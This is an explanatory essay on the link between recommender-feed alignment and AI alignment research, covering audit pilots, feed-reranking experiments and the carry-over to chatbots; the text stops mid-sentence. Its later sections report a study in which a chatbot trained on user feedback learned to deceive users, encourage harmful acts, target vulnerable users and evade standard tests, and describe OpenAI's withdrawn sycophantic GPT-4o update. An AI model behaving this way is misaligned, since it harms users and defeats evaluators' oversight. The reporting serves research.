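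New Zealand's government invited one social media company to take part in the study. In November 2022, GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* summarized the discussions that followed and welcomed a newly announced Christchurch Call project as a pilot "of the kind we advocate". The 2021 proposal was a joint result of AI alignment and recommender alignment, bringing together people from both fields who were concerned about systems that influence their users. But it was only a method, and the pilot turned out to be quite different from what it proposed.

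The project later took on other work. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* lists a 2023 report on having the public help label training data for harmful-content classifiers. It also describes plans to work with European bodies on the audit and transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In 2024, GPAI published another summary of the project's work, covering recommenders and the classifiers that block or demote harmful posts.

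### The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A government report found that online content had played a part in radicalizing him. After the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and technology companies together to adopt the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. According to OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, 55 governments and 18 online service providers have joined. Civil society groups also take part.

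The participants promised to review how their algorithms might lead users to such content, and agreed in 2021 to look for ways to study this. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* recounts that several speakers at their 2022 summit complained that there had been little progress on these commitments and that outsiders still couldn't audit the algorithms.

Ardern and Macron announced the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes that September. It aimed to let independent researchers study recommenders without seeing users' data or companies' secrets. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter, and they chose OpenMined to develop the software. Microsoft also called for the industry to be more open about how its systems work.

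OpenMined's software, PySyft, does this in four steps:

1. The company loads data about its recommender onto a server that it controls, and gives the researcher made-up data with the same structure.
2. The researcher writes code, tests it on the made-up data, and sends it to the company with an explanation.
3. Employees review the request and approve or refuse it.
4. The server runs approved code on the real data and returns only the result.

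A result can still reveal something about a person. If a researcher counts the people who saw a post, then repeats the count without one user, the difference shows whether that user saw it. OpenDP, which makes privacy software, reports that LinkedIn therefore required differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results. With this technique, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a count, a standard method adds noise with an average size of k/ε, where k is the most that one person's data can change the count.

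LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each representing the top post in a user's feed during one session. Suppose, for illustration, that one person can account for at most 100 rows and ε is 0.1. The noise then averages 1,000 rows, which hardly matters if 7 million rows are job posts. But if only 500 rows are extremist posts, the noise is usually larger than the count itself. Each query also uses part of a privacy budget that the company sets, and a total budget of 1 could cover ten such queries. The technique therefore suits broad patterns much better than rare content, which is a serious limit for a project that began with concern about terrorism.

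OpenMined installed the software at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Four outside researchers sent queries, and the first phase ended in November 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion study. The study's dataset linked each video's title, tags and other details to how much the algorithm recommended it. The researchers asked whether the algorithm recommended sexually suggestive videos more than others, and found that it did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive ones.

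The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job posts across industries and how evenly each platform spread its recommendations. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos got 75% of recommendations. An average video in that group therefore received 27 times as many recommendations as an average video outside it. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm treats creators more fairly, because the platforms carry very different content and a few popular videos might dominate Dailymotion under any reasonable ranking.

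The pilot answered different questions from the ones GPAI had proposed.

| | GPAI's 2021 proposal | Christchurch pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Experiments that give users different versions of a recommender | Records of what a recommender had already shown |
| Question | Does the recommender change users' relationship to harmful content? | Which content does the recommender show most? |
| Content studied | Terrorist and violent extremist content | Job posts, suggestive videos and the overall spread of recommendations |
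| What the company had to do | Add measures of harm to its experiments | Load data and approve each query |

Although the pilot solved much of the access problem, records alone can't establish whether a recommender radicalizes anyone. They show what the recommender did, but not what the same users would have done with a different one.

Its results also depended on companies' cooperation. Beers and Toner point out that companies could refuse any question. They suggest that future versions should stop a company from deleting records or substituting a different model, which implies that researchers in the pilot had to trust the data they received. It seems fair to conclude that companies can no longer cite privacy as a reason to refuse every study. OpenMined's claim that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight is too strong, since it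 also wrote that its software wasn't yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Companies can still refuse for other reasons unless the law requires them to cooperate. Beers and Toner mention a proposed American law that would make platforms share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

Twitter's role in the initiative is less clear. At the launch, its head of legal and policy, Vijaya Gadde, told RNZ (2022) that the work would greatly expand researchers' ability to understand algorithms. Beers and Toner mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined names only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as companies where it installed the software.

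The initiative brought in fewer people from alignment research than GPAI's project had. Jack Bandy, whose earlier audit of Apple News is in the Partnership on AI's bibliography, co-wrote its technical report. The questions about how evenly a platform distributes attention come from fairness research. The clearest connection to AI safety came afterwards, when OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They used a more secure setup, in which Anthropic would not see the institute's test questions and the institute would not see the model's weights. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so it tested the procedure without producing new evidence about safety.

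OpenMined's accounts don't describe LinkedIn or Dailymotion changing their recommenders. The finding on suggestive videos gave Dailymotion no obvious reason to change anything, but neither platform had promised to act if the results had been worse.

The Call has moved from New Zealand's government to a non-governmental organization supported by technology companies, according to CADE's *New Zealand transforms Christchurch Call into tech-supported NGO*. The new Christchurch Call Foundation later partnered with ROOST to provide AI tools that help smaller platforms deal with extremist content. OpenMined presented the algorithms initiative at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The foundation was still active in September 2025, with Paul Ash as chief executive.

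### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

IASEAI tries to bring safety and ethics researchers into one association, and recommenders are only a small part of its work. It held its first conference at OECD headquarters in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* lists academics, civil society, industry, media and government among the intended participants. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster.

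The second conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026), an enthusiastic Forbes article about the event, reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. A day of workshops followed. One, "Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety" (Holliday, *Call for Submissions*, 2025), dealt with the problem of combining people's preferences, which Stray and colleagues had raised for feeds. Another, the AIMII workshop, covered manipulation and information integrity, which are concerns for both recommenders and language models.

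One complaint about IASEAI is that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. The separation was not complete in 2026, since the social choice workshop included both in its title and its call. But a workshop has its own organizers and call, so this is little evidence of how the main conference sorted papers, and the complaint remains unresolved. Separate tracks would matter less if papers in both had authors from both fields, and most if each track had its own reviewers and audience, because researchers could then attend the same conference without persuading anyone from the other field.

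IASEAI has given researchers a place to publish joint work. Its 2026 proceedings include *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller's study of how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They describe IASEAI's community as explicitly positioned where safety, ethics and alignment meet. Publishing in the proceedings also gives researchers a career reason to do this work, because AAAI Press is an established publisher. One-off workshops usually can't offer that.

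A conference has no power over the companies whose employees attend it, and neither meeting is known to have produced platform data or a commitment from a developer to change a system. IASEAI is also much younger than the other bodies, but its effect on research should become easier to judge as more proceedings appear, because anyone can count the papers with authors from both fields and check whether those authors keep working together.

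## What did joint experiments on social media feeds find?

Researchers can change a social media feed without the platform's permission if its users agree. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends, so researchers can study or rearrange them before they appear. These experiments have found that reordering a feed can slightly improve how people feel about their political opponents. In the largest experiment, people's experience of the platforms also got slightly worse. The studies that qualify as joint results mostly connect recommender alignment with AI alignment, and only one was designed to protect groups whose views a new ranking might hide.

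### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Belli and Hardt had inferred what Twitter users value from their behavior, whereas Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users directly for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked how each tweet made the person feel, what emotions its author expressed, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

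People had chosen which accounts to follow, so the differences between the two sets show what the algorithm added to those choices. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| What readers reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
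| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users wanted the political tweets it showed them less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. The researchers had also predicted that the ranked feed would make users happier and less angry, because platforms want them to come back. Users did feel happier, but they also felt more anxious, sad and, above all, angry.

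Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person wanted most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other side. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

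This is a problem for the common idea in recommender alignment that platforms should rely more on surveys, because a feed can give users what they ask for and still do little about hostility between groups. However, a small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers chose those without hostility toward political opponents. This was only a simulation with about 20 tweets per person, and a platform would have far more to choose from.

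The political effects held for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, except that Twitter's ranking did not significantly improve left-leaning users' feelings about their own side. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured immediate reactions, which may not last. Twitter's ranking had also influenced whom people followed, so it affected the chronological feed too.

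The audit came out of both AI alignment and recommender alignment research. Carroll and co-author Dragan had already modeled how recommenders change people's preferences, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI paid for the study. The audit's main question, whether behavior reveals what people want, is central to alignment research.

### How a language model reranks a feed

To test a new ranking on real users, researchers have to score posts while the page loads. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide by Tiziano Piccardi and co-workers, describes how a browser extension can capture a feed and change its order. With a language model doing the scoring, the process works like this:

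1. The user opens the feed, and the extension sends the posts to the researchers' server.
2. A model picks out the posts that matter for the experiment, such as political ones.
3. A language model reads each of these posts and rates how far it expresses certain attitudes or qualities.
4. A formula combines the ratings into one score.
5. The server sorts the posts by score or moves some of them down, and the extension displays the new order.

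The researchers' idea of a good feed enters in the third and fourth steps. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took definitions from social science and turned them into ratings that a language model could make. They chose eight attitudes that an earlier study had identified as threats to democracy:

- hostility toward the other party
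- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to associate with the other side
- biased judgment of politicized facts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used these ratings on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Each political post got one point for every attitude it expressed, and they treated posts with at least four points as polarizing. If an author calls the other party's voters scum, tells readers not to befriend them, rejects all compromise and defends violence against them, the post scores at least four points and moves far down the feed. A post criticizing the other party's tax plan might score zero or one, so it would not move down.

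A formula can also use graded ratings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit whose toxicity model Twitter had tested. For one of their algorithms, the formula was:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is the average rating for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. "Persuasion" covers tactics such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating, and "toxicity" covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

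Suppose a well-argued but furious post is rated 0.40 for bridging, 0.60 for persuasion and 0.30 for toxicity, while a milder post is rated 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Ranking by bridging alone would put the furious post first. The full formula reverses the order, giving the furious post a score of −0.05 and the milder post 0.225.

These ratings are proxies, and some failed. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. They dropped others, including one for profanity, for flagging too many constructive posts. Jacobs and Wallach would say the nuance classifier lacked discriminant validity, because it was picking up something other than nuance. An engineer who looked only at the new order of the feed might not notice this problem.

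### Moving hostile posts on X

Affective polarization is dislike of people in the other political party, as opposed to disagreement with their policies. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election changed feeds in several ways, such as showing posts in chronological order, but didn't reduce affective polarization. According to Stray and colleagues, a later study that switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds didn't change it either. Experiments that showed people more content from their political opponents had conflicting results.

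Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these changes were too general, and that a particular kind of post polarizes people. Jia and colleagues had already tested their ratings in the laboratory with a fixed feed, where the new ranking reduced polarization as they had hoped. But Stray and colleagues describe the results from simulated platforms as inconclusive overall, and people may behave differently in their own feeds.

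Piccardi and colleagues recruited American X users in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and political posts made up at least 5% of their feeds. In one experiment, 727 people saw either their normal feed or one with polarizing posts moved down. In the other, 529 people saw either their normal feed or one with extra polarizing posts, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds. The changes lasted a week.

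Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both results are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than 5% of the time, but both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

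The two effects were about the same size, even though the researchers moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day in the first experiment and added only 11 in the second. The benefit of reducing exposure therefore doesn't seem to be proportional to the number of posts moved down, although the estimates are too rough to show what the relationship is.

In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer polarizing posts. Adding such posts had the opposite effect. The survey after the experiment detected neither change, so the effects probably faded quickly.

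Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people visited X, shared posts or liked them. This is weak evidence that a platform could show fewer polarizing posts without losing engagement. People who saw more polarizing posts shared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their comparison group. Those who saw fewer shared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. These differences could be due to chance, but a larger study might confirm that people share less when they see fewer polarizing posts, which would worry a company.

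The researchers also found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Only 425 participants were Republicans, or about 100 in each of the four groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The study, published in *Science* in 2025, is strong evidence for recommender alignment but probably not a joint result. The researchers mostly study communication, psychology and how people use computers, and their definition of harm comes from research on democracy. The study uses no distinctive method from AI alignment or fairness research.

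### Letting users choose the values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users adjust how their feeds were ranked, whereas Piccardi and colleagues decided for their participants which posts to move down. The paper appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes values found in many cultures and how some of them conflict. The system estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and users set the weight of each value.

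For example, a user might give caring for others a weight of 1 and personal achievement a weight of 0.5. A post about volunteering, rated 0.8 for caring and 0.1 for achievement, scores 0.85. A post about a promotion at work, rated 0.1 and 0.9, scores 0.55. If the user swaps the weights, the volunteering post drops to 0.5 and the promotion post rises to 0.95.

In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could create feeds that reflected the values they wanted and were very different from their engagement-ranked feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that Kolluri and colleagues went further and let users rerank their feeds by 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness.

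With these systems, no company or research team has to choose one set of values for everyone. But people in a study have a reason to try the controls, and participants in the 2020 workshop had heard that few platform users ever do. Better controls also wouldn't solve the problem in the Twitter audit, where using people's stated preferences removed their opponents' tweets but not hostility toward those opponents.

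*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* is a borderline case of a joint experiment. It deals with conflicting values, which also concern alignment researchers, but users state their values instead of having the system infer them, and the theory comes from psychology. Its main finding is about users as a whole, not differences between groups.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five ranking algorithms in one experiment. Three came from a contest for new algorithms held by Stray and colleagues, in which experts in related fields judged the entries on scientific interest and practicality. The organizers chose the other two, which used Jigsaw's classifiers and received part of their funding from Jigsaw.

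The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. It was much longer than Piccardi and colleagues' study and had a final sample of 9,386 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of the five algorithms. The table compares each algorithm with normal ranking, using results from a March 2026 preprint. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

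| Algorithm | What it did | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down toxic and manipulative ones | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
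| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable sources across the political spectrum | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |

In the main analysis, which combined all five algorithms, they reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, a statistically significant but very small effect. The polarization measure combined people's warmth toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. On the 100-point warmth scale, people were on average about 40 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other, and the algorithms reduced that gap by about 1.5 points. Taken alone, this change in warmth was not significant at the 5% level.

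Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points and suggest that the results may be replicable. But the comparison is not exact. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while the gap in the new experiment narrowed partly because people became cooler toward their own party.

The effects on use varied by platform. Across all five algorithms, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but these are changes of roughly 7–11%, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X on the computers the study tracked. Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes, which was not significant at the 5% level. X might be able to adopt one of these algorithms without losing engagement,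 while Facebook would have more reason to hesitate.

The algorithms had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even the algorithm that added news didn't significantly improve people's knowledge of it. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, when asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

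The evidence for this worse experience is stronger than the evidence for less polarization. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by ten, the result for user experience would still be significant but the one for polarization wouldn't.

Stray and colleagues also compared groups by party, race and gender. The effect on polarization did not differ significantly between groups, but some other effects differed greatly. Knowledge of the news fell by 0.15 SD among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats, so a company that checked only the average would see no effect. The decline in user experience was mostly among Democrats. With so many comparisons, a few differences would appear by chance, but the difference in news knowledge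 is probably too large to be one of them.

The effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues also expect that people would write more constructive posts if the algorithm rewarded them. But people could instead learn to imitate whatever the classifiers detect, for example by adding a touching personal story to an otherwise hostile post. An experiment that changes only some readers' feeds can't show which would happen. Of the more than 17,000 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar for all the algorithms.

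The challenge came out of both recommender alignment and AI alignment research. Stray led it from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Hadfield-Menell was one of the judges, and Milli helped build Diverse Approval. Political scientists, psychologists and economists contributed most of the outcome measures and the statistical design. Fairness research had less influence. The study compared effects on different groups of readers but did not examine whether the algorithms demoted some groups' posts more than others.

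### Guaranteeing large groups a place

A classifier that rewards civility can silence people. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African American English and comments about experiences of racism. Similarly, ranking by diverse approval may favor moderate comments over what many people on either side want to say. The paper addresses both problems with justified representation, a rule from social choice theory originally meant for electing committees.

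Suppose a platform highlights k comments for n users. A group deserves representation if it has at least n/k members who all approve of the same comment. A selection satisfies the rule if at least one member of every such group approves of at least one highlighted comment. Among the selections that satisfy the rule, the platform chooses the one with the highest total score for engagement, civility or another quality it wants to promote.

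The rule can change a ranking. In an example adapted from the paper, a platform has 12 users, six on the left and six on the right, and room for three comments, so any four users who agree on a comment deserve representation.

| Comment | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Diverse approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 of 6 (the same person each time) | 1 of 6 (the same person each time) | 1/6 each |

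Each comment's score is the lower of its two approval rates. A platform that maximizes the total score would choose comments 3, 4 and 5, and ten of the 12 users would see nothing they approve of. This breaks the rule, because the five unrepresented users on the left all approve of comment 1, and the five on the right all approve of comment 2. The platform therefore has to include comments 1 and 2, which leaves one place for comment 3. Every user now approves of at least one highlighted comment, but the total score falls from 3/6 to 1/6.

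The paper calls the ratio between these totals, here 3, the price of justified representation. If the users form g groups, with g less than k, and everyone within each group agrees on at least one comment, the ratio is at most k/(k − g). This maximum is 3 for two groups and three places. For two groups and ten places it is 1.25, so the platform loses at most a fifth of its score. Without such groups, the ratio can be as high as k for diverse approval, and it has no upper limit for a classifier that uses only a comment's text.

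Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests from two online discussions, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments with the rule and eight without it. The rule reduced the share of people who approved of none of the selected comments from 18% to 5% when they ranked by engagement, and from 15% to 4% when they ranked by diverse approval. The average price was only 1.05 for engagement and 1.06 for diverse approval. With both scores, the rule improved representation for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants on every question, even though it used no information about their politics.

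To the researchers' surprise, ranking by Jigsaw's bridging classifiers satisfied the rule on all ten questions without being required to. The average price of 1.18 that they still report comes from the fast, approximate method they used to apply the rule. Applying it exactly would not have changed the selection, because the best selection already satisfied it. The classifiers' success may also be partly an artifact of how approval was estimated. The discussion software estimated most people's approval from a small number of votes, and Revel and colleagues suggest that it may have overestimated approval of long comments, which the classifiers also tend to favor. The score used for ranking included the nuance classifier, which Stray and colleagues dropped because it mostly detected length.

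Most fairness methods require a platform to know or guess its users' race, gender or religion, which raises privacy and legal problems. Justified representation instead groups people by what they approve of, so the groups can be different for a city budget and a basketball game. But it guarantees nothing to a group smaller than n/k, where n is the number of users and k is the number of places in the feed. With eight places, the threshold is 12.5% of users, so the guarantee would not cover the Spanish readers in the invented city, who were 10% of the feed's audience.

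The paper is joint work across the fields, and it deals with fairness more directly than the other feed studies. Revel and colleagues worked at Meta, Milli had come from alignment research, and an appendix compares the rule with standard fairness methods. Seth Lazar, who helped organize the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety, gave feedback. But the team only reranked old comments, so their results don't show how live users would respond. A platform would also have to decide whose approval counts and would probably have to estimate that approval from likes and upvotes. If people like comments they don't really approve of, the rule could guarantee those comments a place.

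## Did the collaboration carry over to language models?

Some of the work on feeds carried over to language models, mainly because a few researchers worked on both. Fairness researchers' ideas about measurement also reached people who train chatbots. But in 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a chatbot update because it flattered users. The company explained the failure without mentioning research on feeds, though recommender researchers had already proposed some of its remedies.

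### Why user approval resembles engagement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have usually paid people to rate a model's answers. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, are attractive because, like clicks on a feed, they are free, keep arriving after release and show what satisfies customers. Both kinds of feedback are proxies for whether the system helped. A company can release a chatbot, record how people respond, retrain it on those responses and repeat the process, much as platforms do with recommenders.

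A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, which makes it closer to the survey answers that recommender researchers wanted platforms to use. If chatbots can exploit thumbs-up ratings, recommender systems may be able to exploit survey answers too.

Chatbots also differ from feeds in ways that could make the problem worse. A chatbot can write whatever a particular user would like to read, instead of only choosing among existing posts as a feed does. A model trained on paid ratings usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. When a model is trained on user feedback, the judge is the person in the conversation, and the chatbot may have notes about them from earlier conversations.

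### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from this kind of training. They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already behaved safely in almost every test conversation. They used simulated users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. There were four kinds of conversation:

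- **Therapy:** the user has a problem, such as gambling or drug use, and wants encouragement to continue.
- **Booking:** the user asks for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

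When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot began producing them within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling her pharmacy's medication was a "clever" plan, and advised her on how to hide it. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks when users asked for advice. It had often agreed with users' political views before the training, and afterwards it agreed even with extreme ones.

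Real users wouldn't all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The chatbot's notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating everyone else normally. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it still learned to target the users who liked red.

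In another version, half the users were vulnerable, but nothing in the notes or the first message distinguished them. The chatbot had to infer from the conversation which users were vulnerable, and it made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Targeting makes the problem hard to detect with standard tests. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of them and to nobody else. Among 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, about 18 would be harmful, so someone who read them all would notice. But a standard test might find none, because its questions don't include the clues that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues' chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2% of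 users were vulnerable, their scores were no different from the original model's.

Outsiders usually can't read people's conversations with chatbots. Carroll told a newspaper, in comments that Slashdot reproduced, that this could make harm from chatbots harder to find than harm on social media, where views and likes are public.

The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from making false claims to talking users out of the booking, for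 example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Like the recommender simulations, this result shows what training can exploit if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many do. Some of the conversations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice conversations a harmful choice led to a good experience for the user, which improved the chatbot's ratings. Williams and colleagues repeated the basic result with larger models, but even the largest was small compared with commercial chatbots. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real participants, which found that training on human ratings could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

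The new paper clearly carries over work from recommender research. Carroll and Dragan had both worked on the 2022 study of recommenders that change their users' preferences, and the paper cites that study along with those by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

The failure differed slightly from that of Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which changed its users. The chatbot mostly found users whose ratings were already a poor guide to their interests, which is more like clickbait than a feed that slowly changes people's tastes. Williams and colleagues therefore call it feedback gaming and avoid the word "tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where slower influence might appear, but the training was too unstable to show whether it would.

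### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

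OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The arithmetic is the same as for a feed. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has half the weight of the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, 1.05 to 1.00. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.40 to 1.30. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval has more than two-thirds the weight of the main signal.

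The thumbs-up signal probably contributed to the problem, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have caused it alone. OpenAI didn't say how heavily it weighted that signal against others, and it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

During OpenAI's review, some expert testers felt that the updated model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because those users had liked it. In its first statement, posted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

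Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps such commitments. It would help if developers published how often their models give sycophantic replies, measured the same way for every release, with separate results for people who rely heavily on the chatbot.

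Recommender researchers had proposed similar measures. Stray and colleagues recommended guardrails to keep later product changes from undoing an improvement, and Knott and colleagues wanted companies to measure harm in the experiments they already ran on users. OpenAI didn't mention these proposals or any other research on recommenders in its explanation, so on the public evidence it rediscovered them. The Washington Post made the connection, reporting that the update had used versions of the methods in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment. Carroll told the paper that he had known about the economic incentives but hadn't expected major companies to adopt the practice so soon.

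### How a reward model handles disagreement

Even if every rating were sincere and well informed, people would still disagree about what a chatbot should do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The usual training method hides this disagreement. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a single score, r, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

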